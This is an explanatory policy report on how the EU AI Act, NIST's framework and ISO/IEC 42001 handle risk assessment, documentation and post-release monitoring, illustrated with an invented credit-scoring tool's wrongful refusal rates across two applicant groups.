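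There are two assessments because a company that did only the risk assessment, however carefully, could miss most of the harm. ISMS.online's *AI Risk Management*, a software vendor's guide, explains that the risk assessment concentrates on the organisation itself, while the impact assessment covers effects on individuals, groups and society. The guide calls confusing the two one of the most common mistakes. If the bank turns away 1,800 good customers, it loses some interest income, which it could reasonably treat as a minor risk. But one of those customers might lose the chance to buy the car they need to get to work.

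NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches its subcategories to the clauses in the final draft of the ISO standard. The table matches the estimate of likelihood and magnitude in Map 5.1 mainly to the ISO risk assessment, and the evaluation of fairness and bias to the guidance on assessing impacts on people and society. This fits the division between the two assessments and suggests that a bank looking for unfair treatment of group B should start with the impact assessment.

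The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), does not prescribe a method for either task. According to its introduction, it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and organisations can combine other frameworks with their own experience. A company could therefore use NIST's functions as its method within an ISO management system. An auditor can check that the company has criteria for deciding which risks to accept and applies them consistently, but the standard gives no maximum error rate to check those criteria against.

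### A worked example: how many wrongful refusals are acceptable?

The following figures are invented. Of the bank's 80,000 applicants in group A, 48,000 are creditworthy, meaning they would repay the loan. In group B, 10,000 of the 20,000 applicants are creditworthy. The tool wrongly refuses 10% of the creditworthy people in group A and 18% of those in group B. The provider then retrains the model on more repayment records from group B, which cuts that group's wrongful refusal rate to 12%. Approvals of people who would not repay stay the same.

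| | Group A | Group B before retraining | Group B after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 48,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Creditworthy but refused | 4,800 (10%) | 1,800 (18%) | 1,200 (12%) |
| Creditworthy and approved | 43,200 | 8,200 | 8,800 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 4,800 | 800 | 800 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% | 48% |
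| Approval rate divided by group A's | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The retraining gives 600 more creditworthy people a loan and raises the ratio of the two approval rates from 0.75 to 0.80. The 0.80 threshold comes from US employment practice. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, federal agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This was a rule of thumb for deciding which hiring practices to examine, not a definition of discrimination, and it has no special status in EU law. The provider of a lending tool might still use it because it is simple and well known.

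But the ratio is a poor measure of wrongful refusals. The bank could also reach 0.80 by refusing 3,000 more people in group A, which would help nobody in group B, or by lending to 600 more people in group B who will not repay, while still refusing 1,800 who would. Even a perfect tool would reach only 0.83 in this example, because 60% of applicants in group A are creditworthy, compared with 50% in group B.

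Other reasonable metrics give different results. After the retraining, creditworthy people are still refused more often in group B (12%) than in group A (10%). But among refused applications, 15% of the refusals in group A are mistakes, compared with about 11.5% in group B, so group A now seems worse off. Before the retraining, these figures were 15% and about 16%. A loan officer reviewing refused applications would hardly have noticed a difference, even though the tool was wrongly refusing creditworthy people in group B at almost twice the rate of those in group A.

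A real provider would also have less information than the table contains. Nobody knows for certain whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The provider can estimate this from similar people who did get loans, or the bank can lend to a small random sample of those it would normally refuse, which costs money. The provider also needs to know who belongs to group B, which may require sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

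All three frameworks require a judgement about whether 12% is acceptable, and none sets a numerical threshold. Under Article 9, the provider has to judge the residual risk acceptable and should also have reduced it through design as far as technically feasible. Reaching a ratio of 0.80 therefore isn't a good reason to stop if another round of retraining could bring the rate down to 10%. Under NIST's framework, acceptability depends on the tolerance that the organisation recorded. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it depends on the organisation's risk criteria and on what management approves.

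### Should the rules set a number?

The main argument for not setting a number is that AI systems are too varied for a single limit. Missing a tumour is much worse than refusing a loan for a holiday, and a tool that makes many mistakes may still be better than the people it replaces. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) discusses the same issue in Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. EU product law normally leaves such details to standards, and the paper adds that there is generally no scientific consensus across fields on acceptable thresholds, error rates or trade-offs, so setting them would be extremely complex.

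A fixed number can also become a target. A provider that only has to reach 0.80 may choose the cheapest way to get there, even if it helps nobody in group B, as with some of the ways in the example. It may then stop improving its system once it has passed. What is technically feasible changes quickly, so a limit that was demanding when legislators wrote it could be very easy to meet a few years later.

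Someone has to choose a number for acceptable risk, and at present that is usually the company selling the system. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites a standard definition of risk appetite as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or keep. That definition makes sense when a company is risking its own money, but applicants bear much of the harm from a scoring tool, and Article 9 of the Act doesn't give them a say in how much is acceptable. Two companies selling equally accurate tools could reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

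The lack of a numerical limit also makes enforcement harder. An authority that thinks 12% is too high has to show that the provider's judgement was wrong, and the provider will have documented its reasons. Legislators left the detail to the standards bodies, but the draft standard leaves the acceptable levels to providers. If the final version does the same, a provider that follows it will be able to show that it used a proper method to set its limit, but not that the limit was strict enough.

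The variety of AI systems is a convincing argument against setting one limit for all of them, but a much weaker one against setting a limit for a single use such as consumer credit, where lenders make similar decisions about similar loans and already keep detailed records. A regulator could publish default limits for wrongful refusals and for the gap between groups, and let providers depart from them if they explained why. US agencies used the four-fifths ratio in a similar way, as a reason to look more closely at a practice and not as proof that it was unlawful. The regulator would have to choose the metrics carefully and update the figures, and some providers would still aim only for the minimum. But a refused applicant, or an authority acting for one, would at least have something to compare the provider's own limit with.

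## What must be written down, and who can see it?

Documentation lets people who didn't build a system find out what its builders knew, what they decided and why, and challenge those decisions. For example, a refused applicant can dispute the error rate the provider considered acceptable only if someone wrote it down.

Suppose a woman in group B applies for a loan in March 2028, is refused and complains in November. An investigator would want to know which version of the tool scored her, what income figure it received and whether a loan officer looked at the result. The investigator would also ask why the provider thought the tool was good enough to use when it refused 12% of creditworthy people in group B.

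The AI Act spreads this information over four records: the technical documentation, the automatic logs, the instructions for the deployer and an entry in a public register.

### The technical documentation

Under Article 11, the provider writes the technical documentation before release and keeps it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which Osborne Clarke reproduce in their marked-up copy of the Act. For the scoring tool, the most important are:

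- the tool's purpose and version, and how it works with other software
- how the provider built it, including the main design choices, the assumptions about the people it will score and any trade-offs
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- the test data, metrics and results, in reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable sources of discrimination
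- the risk management system, later changes to the tool and the plan for monitoring it after release

The record of trade-offs is especially useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. A test report gives the 12%, but not why the provider stopped there. If the provider decided against more retraining because the model would then have approved too many people who couldn't repay, that reasoning belongs in the file, and a regulator can check whether it was true.

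Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after they place the system on the market. A bank that still runs the same copy in the eleventh year could therefore find that the provider has thrown the documentation away. Member states must decide how authorities can still get the documents if a provider goes bankrupt within the ten years.

The ten-year rule in Article 18 covers documents, with no mention of old versions of the model or the data used to train and test it. The Act also requires providers to delete any sensitive data they used to look for bias once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An investigator in 2032 might therefore be able to read the signed report on group B but not repeat the test. The deletion rule protects the people in the data, but it may also make a vague test report impossible to correct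 later.

### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice new risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum that logs must contain, including the time of each use and the people who checked the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A log with only the date and the score might be enough to show that refusals are rising, but not that the tool had misread the woman's income. Reconstructing her case would also require a record of the inputs, the model version and the loan officer's decision.

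The provider and the bank must each keep the logs they control. If the tool runs on the bank's computers, the bank will control most of them. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. The woman complained after eight months, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted her record.

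Six months would be hard to defend as a suitable period for keeping logs on loans that run for years. Banks must also keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Data-protection law, however, doesn't let companies keep personal data longer than they need it. The provider and the bank should agree on the retention period before the first application comes in.

### Instructions and the public register

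Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions they can understand and use. The instructions must state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate and the human oversight it needs. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and read the logs. The provider must report how the tool performs for specific groups "when appropriate", and would find it hard to justify leaving this out for a lending tool whose error rates differ between groups.

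Article 49 requires the provider to register itself and the tool in an EU database before releasing the tool. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is available and a copy of the provider's declaration that the tool complies with the Act. Article 71 makes most of the database public. The provider must also upload the instructions for use, so a journalist could look up the tool's declared accuracy without asking the company.

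Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section of the database, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Public authorities must register as deployers, and they may not use a listed high-risk system if they find that it isn't in the database. Private deployers don't have to register, so a member of the public could find the scoring tool in the database but not the names of the banks that use it.

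### Lighter rules for smaller companies and exempted systems

The original Act let small and medium-sized companies provide the technical documentation in a simplified way. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission has to provide a form, and companies that choose the simplified route must use it. They still have to cover the elements in Annex IV, so how much work they save will depend on how much detail the form requires.

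A company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its system could do. A software company with 40 employees could sell the tool that scores all 100,000 of the bank's applicants. The case for a shorter form is that a small company has fewer people to write the file, and a short, accurate document can be more useful than a long one.

The Omnibus also shortened the register entry for systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). The entry no longer has to include a summary of the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is available. It must still name the exemption condition the provider relies on, such as that the system only prepares for an assessment. The full reasons stay in the provider's own written assessment, which authorities can request but the public can't.

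### Records under NIST and ISO

NIST's framework calls for a lot of documentation but leaves its form to the organisation. Fifteen of the 18 outcomes NIST lists under the map function include documenting something. Other functions add an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6), clear roles (Govern 2.1) and details of test sets, metrics and tools (Measure 2.1). NIST sets no retention period and gives outsiders no right to see the records.

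The record of unmeasured risks under Measure 1.1 is more direct than anything in Annex IV. The scoring tool's provider would have to write down that the 12% figure is partly an estimate. A bank that reads only the test results could easily miss this.

ISO/IEC 42001 uses the term "documented information" for the documents and records that an organisation must keep and control. They include its AI policy, the results of its risk and impact assessments, and evidence from internal audits and management reviews. The organisation sets the retention periods itself.

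The organization must also write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies and explains why it leaves others out. The standard's reference list includes controls on technical documentation, event logs and information for users. Suppose the software company leaves out the control on suppliers, explaining that it builds everything itself. An auditor can challenge that explanation after finding that the company bought repayment records from a credit bureau.

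The Statement of Applicability contains no test results. The bank could learn from it that the company has a procedure for event logs, but not what the logs contain or how often the tool is wrong.

### Who can see each record

| Record | Minimum retention | Public | Deployer | Outside auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | 10 years from release | No | Only what the contract provides | Yes, if the Act requires an outside assessment | Yes |
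| EU logs | Normally 6 months | No | Yes, if under its control | Can ask for them as evidence in such an assessment | Yes, on request |
| EU instructions for use | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | Mostly, through the database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU registration entry | None stated | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records under NIST's framework | None | If the organisation agrees | If the organisation agrees | If the organisation agrees | Only under other laws |
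| ISO Statement of Applicability | Set by the organisation | If the organisation agrees | If the organisation agrees | Yes, for certification | Only under other laws |

Regulators have the widest access. Market surveillance authorities can get full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after other tests and checks have proved insufficient.

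An equality body investigating how group B is treated can also get documents it needs for its work. Since the Omnibus, it asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or the bank if necessary. This adds a step, but the equality body doesn't have to argue with the company. Officials must protect confidential information, so they may learn exactly why a tool works badly for one group but be unable to publish the details.

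The woman sees much less. The Act gives her a right to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, and data-protection law lets her ask for her own data. Neither gives her the technical documentation. She could compare the bank's explanation with the published instructions, but testing the provider's reasoning would normally require an authority to take up her complaint.

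### Voluntary public reports under the Hiroshima code

Through a separate scheme, the OECD asks organisations to publish an account of how they manage AI risk. The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The OECD built the reporting framework for this code at the G7's request and opened it in February 2025.

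According to OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), the framework covers the code's 11 actions under seven themes, including risk evaluation, security and incident management. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme's main page, invites developers, providers and deployers to take part and says their reports will be published. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. This is weaker than an audit because each organisation vouches for itself.

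The first round produced 25 reports in 2025. An early analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito covers 20 organisations. A simpler version of the questionnaire followed in May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

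Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. More may follow, since the OECD will include those submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. The number is still small for a scheme open to the whole industry, and organisations that volunteer probably have better documentation than those that don't.

OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) examines what the reports contain about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by using other software. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of these report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These figures are self-reported, and an organisation may do more or less than it reports.

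### How good is the documentation?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) provides the most systematic figures on public documentation. It scores developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, on what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens after release.

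The fall is less certain than the low score. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that this was the first edition to change the original criteria. The edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the sample. Adding companies can't account for the drop in Meta's own score from 60 to 31, but the new criteria might account for part of it.

Thirteen companies took part or had their public material assessed, and Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of scores, at around 75, 35 and 15 points. IBM scored highest. The differences partly follow business models. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell to other businesses received about five times as many points as the rest for information on how they built their models. Business customers may be asking for this information before they buy, but four companies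 are too few to rule out other reasons.

The scores could also depend on who prepared each company's report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose reports the researchers prepared. A company that submits its own report can add facts that outsiders would miss. All the companies have had time to release newer models since then, so the scores may not describe their current documentation.

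The index measures what companies tell the public, so a company's score, whether 15 or 75, doesn't show how good its internal records or its model are. But low disclosure can cause trouble down the supply chain. If the scoring tool's provider builds on another company's model, it may have to describe data it has never seen. The AI Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to providing the necessary information.

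A larger but older study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) by Weixin Liang and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Model cards are the short descriptions that developers publish with their models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The cards were voluntary, so the study is weak evidence of how companies will behave under a legal duty, but it does suggest that developers tend to skip the parts a bank would most need to read.

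### Paperwork and machine-readable records

A common complaint about documentation duties is that staff write the documents shortly before an audit, copy most of the text from the last version and file them where nobody reads them. The risk of useless paperwork is greatest for systems that change often. If the software company retrains its tool every quarter, it will produce 40 versions in ten years, and a file that people update by hand can easily end up describing a model no longer in use.

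EU legislators accepted part of the complaint, writing in the preamble to the Omnibus that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. The simplified form and shorter register entry reduce how much must be written, but they don't ensure that the file is updated when the system changes.

A document can be useful even if nobody reads it. A signed test report records what the provider knew on a certain date, so the provider can't easily claim years later that nobody had noticed the problem with group B. Having to write down a reason for accepting 12% may also lead someone on the team to question it.

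Some researchers and standards groups want to replace part of the text with machine-readable records, so that software can find and compare each fact. For the scoring tool, separate fields might hold the model version, test date, metric, group, result and limit. The testing software would fill them in. If the company tried to release version 9 but the latest result for group B came from version 8, a program could block the release or alert the bank.

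Golpayegani and colleagues proposed a format of this kind in *AI Cards* (2024). Each card describes a system's technical details, context of use and risk management, both as an overview for people and as structured data that companies can exchange. SPDX, an existing format for listing software components, added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024. A provider could use them to track which data and outside models went into each version of its system.

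The AI Act requires the public database to be machine-readable, allows the declaration of conformity to be, and entitles equality bodies to receive documents in a machine-readable format. It prescribes the contents of the technical documentation but no common data format. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the monitoring plan and provided for a voluntary template instead, to give providers more flexibility. That makes sense for companies with unusual systems, but a regulator can't easily compare 200 scoring tools if every provider names and arranges the fields differently.

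Structured records work best for facts that software can check, such as dates, versions and test results. A program can confirm that 12% is below a 15% limit, but not that 15% was a sensible limit or that the people in the test resembled the bank's applicants. The provider has to explain those choices in ordinary sentences, and someone who understands lending has to read the explanation.

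## What must be monitored and corrected after a system is released?

A provider's documentation can become out of date within a year of release. The AI Act therefore gives the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system duties that last as long as the system is in use. The provider collects data on how the system performs, the deployer monitors it in daily use, and either may have to take it out of use. The Act doesn't set a method or frequency for these checks. Choosing a method is hard for a credit-scoring tool, because a bank can see which of its loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

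### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 covers post-market monitoring, the EU term for a provider's systematic collection and review of data on a system already in use. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires providers to actively gather and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime rather than wait for complaints. Providers must be able to judge from this data whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and risk management. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

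Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the bank installs a fraud detector that rejects some applications before they reach the scoring tool. If the detector wrongly rejects many recent immigrants, the remaining applicants from group B will no longer resemble the people in the provider's tests, even though the scoring tool itself has not changed.

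According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring lets providers learn from experience and correct problems in time. The recital also mentions systems that keep learning after release, whose risks can change without a new version.

The bank holds most of the data that the software company needs. Article 72 mentions deployers, such as the bank, as a possible source, and the bank has to inform the company "where relevant", but neither rule specifies which figures the bank must send or how often. The company should settle this in the sales contract.

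A useful monitoring plan for the scoring tool would name the metrics and groups to check, how often to check them, how large a change would start an investigation, and who decides what to do. The Commission's guidance on such plans, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists this date. Providers of listed systems will have three months to use the guidance before their high-risk duties begin.

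The European Union calls the template voluntary in the preamble to the Omnibus, but the amended article is less clear about a bank that builds its own scoring tool. The bank may include the monitoring in systems it already runs under financial services law, if this protects people equally well, yet the article describes it as doing so "using the template". The software company can't use this option because it isn't a financial institution.

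### Do the monitoring duties already apply?

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72 and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, are in Chapter IX and keep the general start date of 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives that date for incident reporting, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives it for both articles.

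In practice, the two articles probably don't apply to any systems yet. They cover high-risk systems, but the rules that define those systems and the requirements a provider would monitor are both in the postponed part. The transitional rule for older systems supports this reading, because its exemption isn't limited to the postponed sections. A scoring tool on sale in December 2026 would therefore be exempt from Article 72 for now, even if someone could already classify it as high-risk.

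This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a court could disagree. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, warns companies not to assume a blanket postponement. A company that plans to sell a new tool in 2028 also has a practical reason to start early, because it can't recognise a change in performance without earlier figures for comparison.

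### The bank's duty to monitor and suspend use

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties. The bank must follow the tool's instructions when using and monitoring it. If the bank controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A bank that replaced applicants' actual incomes with regional averages would have trouble meeting this requirement.

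If the bank has reason to believe that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under EU product law, a product presents a risk if it could cause more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A sharp rise in wrong refusals for one ethnic group might meet this test, but a few wrong refusals wouldn't, since every scoring tool makes some. The bank doesn't need proof before it acts, but it does need to check its figures to notice such a rise.

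Suspending the tool would be expensive because loan officers would have to decide all of the bank's 100,000 applications a year, or about 400 every working day. A manager with no alternative ready will be tempted to wait for better evidence before suspending it. The bank could reduce that temptation by keeping a simple scorecard in reserve and testing it now and then.

Under Article 26, banks count as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplicate work, because banks already check their lending models and supervisors examine those checks. But the governance rules are largely meant to keep a bank sound, and refusing good customers in group B rarely threatens its survival. A bank could monitor its losses thoroughly and hardly look at wrongful refusals. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the bank's duties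 to inform others and suspend use probably remain.

### Correction, withdrawal and recall

The provider has to act earlier than the bank. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This duty applies even if the provider hasn't found the system to be dangerous, so a missing log function could be enough to trigger it.

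Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. If the software company finds that version 9 of its tool misreads the income of self-employed people, it could withdraw version 9 so that no more banks install it. It would also have to fix, disable or recall the copies in use. The difference is small for software that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch every customer back to version 8 in an afternoon. A bank that runs the tool on its own computers has to install the correction itself, so the provider must tell it about the problem.

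If the tool also presents a risk as product law defines it, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the bank if the bank reported the problem. The provider must tell the market surveillance authority, and any outside body that issued a certificate for the system, what is wrong and what it has done about it.

Article 20 is hardest to apply to errors that have no legal limit. Suppose the provider decided before release to accept a wrongful refusal rate of up to 15% in group B, and later estimates the rate at 16%. By its own criteria the residual risk is no longer acceptable, which gives it reason to think that the tool doesn't comply. If it had chosen 20%, the same finding might not require any action. A provider that sets a strict limit therefore takes on more duties later, which is a reason for authorities to examine the limit before the monitoring results.

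### Which changes require a new assessment?

A provider's corrections can change a system enough to require a new conformity assessment. The Act calls such a change a substantial modification. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, ordinary changes in a system over time have no legal consequences in principle, but the provider should anticipate them in its risk management.

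The software company can therefore avoid a new assessment every quarter by planning its retraining in advance. Its original file could state that it will retrain the same kind of model on new repayment records, run the same tests and release the new version only if wrongful refusals in group B stay below 15%. A version that follows this plan shouldn't count as a substantial modification. If the company adds applicants' social media data or extends the tool to a new purpose, it probably needs a new assessment.

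The Act requires a detailed description of such planned changes but doesn't define how detailed it must be. A plan that only reserved the right to retrain "when necessary" would make the rule almost meaningless. The tests and limits in a plan are the useful part, because an authority can check whether each new version met them.

A bank that substantially modifies the tool becomes the provider of the modified version and would need information that only the software company has. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider to share enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. The original provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This exemption can help a company that sells general software,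 but not one that sells a credit-scoring tool.

### Older systems and the incentive not to fix them

How long an older scoring tool stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change to its design. According to a recital in the original Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, "significant change" is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification." A provider that retrains its tool every quarter can therefore check whether the retraining affects compliance or the tool's purpose, instead of treating every new version as a new system.

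However, the comparison works poorly for an older tool. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it in the original conformity assessment, but an exempt tool never had that assessment. A strict authority could conclude that no retraining was planned, while a lenient one could accept the provider's ordinary development plan from 2027 in place of an assessment. The recital also mentions changes to a system's intended purpose, whereas the transitional rule mentions only changes to its design. A provider that starts selling an unchanged tool for a new kind of lending could therefore argue that the tool is still exempt.

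The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave faults alone. Suppose an older tool wrongly refuses 18% of creditworthy people in group B. The provider can go on selling it unchanged, but if it redesigns the model to bring this down to 12%, it may have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment. Legislators had a good reason to protect companies that had built systems under the old rules, but they could have exempted changes that only reduce a known harm. Discrimination law may still force the provider's customers to demand a correction.

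### What the bank's figures can reveal

Even a bank that wants to find problems will have trouble detecting small ones quickly. In the earlier example, 20,000 people in group B apply each year, or about 1,667 a month, and the tool approves 48% of them after retraining. The monthly approval rate will vary by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For an approval rate *p* and *n* applications, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which here is about 1.2 percentage points.

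Now suppose the true rate falls to 46%. The bank investigates whenever the observed rate is more than two standard errors below 48%.

| Period | Applications from group B | Standard error | Chance of noticing a fall to 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,667 | 1.2 points | About 36% |
| One quarter | 5,000 | 0.7 points | About 80% |
| One year | 20,000 | 0.35 points | Over 99% |

A 2-point fall is hard to distinguish from chance in a single month, but it stands out over a year. By then, the tool will have approved 400 fewer people. A more sensitive alarm would also produce more false alarms. Even with the two-standard-error rule, a bank that checked 20 groups every month would get a false alarm about every other month, and staff who investigate too many of them may stop taking alarms seriously.

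Quarterly retraining makes this harder because each version is in use for only three months, so a full year of data mixes four versions. The provider can partly solve the problem by combining figures from several banks. With ten similar banks, it would have ten times as many applications each month as a single bank, and the monthly standard error would fall to about 0.4 points. This is a strong argument for giving the provider its own monitoring duty instead of leaving the work to each bank.

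The banks would have to do the counting, though. The Omnibus lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they may not pass that data to anyone else. A bank could instead send the provider monthly totals that don't identify anyone. The European Union added that this permission doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias, so a bank can decide not to collect the data, and it would then have no totals to send.

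### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

Loan approvals can fall even when the tool is working properly. If a recession leaves fewer people able to repay, a good tool should refuse more applications. To check whether the tool is wrongly refusing people, the bank would need to know which refused applicants would have repaid, and it can't observe that.

This gap is serious because the same fall to 46% could have different causes. To take two hypothetical ones, the tool could have become worse at recognising good borrowers while the applicants stayed the same, or fewer applicants could be creditworthy while the tool works as well as before.

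| Group B over one year | Before | The tool gets worse | The economy gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Creditworthy but refused | 1,200 (12%) | 1,600 (16%) | 1,140 (12%) |
| Approved | 9,600 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Approved but don't repay | 800 (8.3%) | 800 (8.7%) | 840 (9.1%) |

The bank can observe only the last two rows. The number of approvals is the same under both explanations, and the default rates differ by about 0.4 points, too little to distinguish reliably from chance using one year's loans. The bank also can't know who defaulted until the loans have run. If the tool has become worse, the provider should correct it, because wrongful refusals have passed its 15% limit. But the bank sees slightly more defaults under either explanation, and would naturally react by lending even less.

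The most direct solution is the random lending experiment described earlier. Of 500 refused applicants in group B who were given loans, about 74 would repay if the tool had got worse, and about 53 if the economy had. That difference is usually enough to tell which explanation is right. But more than 400 of the loans would go bad, which would cost the bank money and leave many borrowers with debts they can't pay. The bank could limit the harm by making only small loans to people just below the cut-off, but it would then learn less about applicants further below it.

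Other signs are easier and faster to check. The bank can see whether applicants' incomes, ages or lengths of credit history now differ from those in the training data, and it can count successful appeals. None of these measures the wrongful refusal rate, but they can give the bank reason to investigate before a year has passed.

### Monitoring under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's framework divides similar work among several outcomes. Under Measure 2.4, the organisation monitors how the system and its components behave in production. Measure 3.1 covers the staff, methods and records for tracking risks over time, including unexpected ones. Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with current techniques. For a bank, these would include wrongful refusals.

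Measure 3.3 calls for organisations to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use this feedback in their evaluations. Article 72 of the EU Act has no equivalent, although a provider could count appeals among its "other sources" of data. Appeals are especially useful in lending because a bank has few other ways to find applicants it wrongly refused. Appeals aren't a representative sample, since people who know the system well are more likely to appeal.

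On correction, Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to override or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so. Manage 4.1 calls for the monitoring plan to be implemented, with procedures for appeals, incidents, recovery, changes and retirement. Manage 4.2 calls for improvements to be built into updates. A bank could follow all of this and switch the tool off more quickly than the AI Act requires. It could also keep using a faulty tool, and NIST would have no power to stop it.

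Under clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides what to measure, how to measure it and when to analyse the results. Under clause 10, when the organisation finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar failures and review whether the correction worked.

The last of these steps is easy to neglect. Article 20 of the AI Act requires correction, but it doesn't separately require the provider to check after six months that the correction helped. A company with an ISO management system would make that check routinely. The standard's weakness is that the company often sets the requirement itself. If the software company never set a limit for wrongful refusals in group B, a rise from 12% to 16% might not count as a failure.

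### US federal agencies under M-25-21

NIST's guidance is voluntary for companies, but the US government has binding rules for its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set out such rules in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum doesn't apply to private banks or national security systems.

The memorandum concentrates on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Access to credit is among the examples, so a scoring tool that a federal agency used for government-backed loans would normally count. For such systems, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

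- test the system before using it
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor its performance and possible adverse effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and accountability
- offer affected people a remedy or appeal
- consult users and the public

The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the setting in which the agency uses it. Agencies had until April 2026 to implement and document the practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work.

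The stop rule is stricter than Article 26 of the EU Act, since a missing impact assessment can be enough to trigger it. Each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact and when to grant waivers, so the rule's effect depends largely on how many systems agencies classify as high-impact and how freely they grant waivers. The public can follow part of this through the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish. An entry can show that an agency has a monitoring procedure, but it is weak evidence of what the monitoring found.

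### How mature are the monitoring methods?

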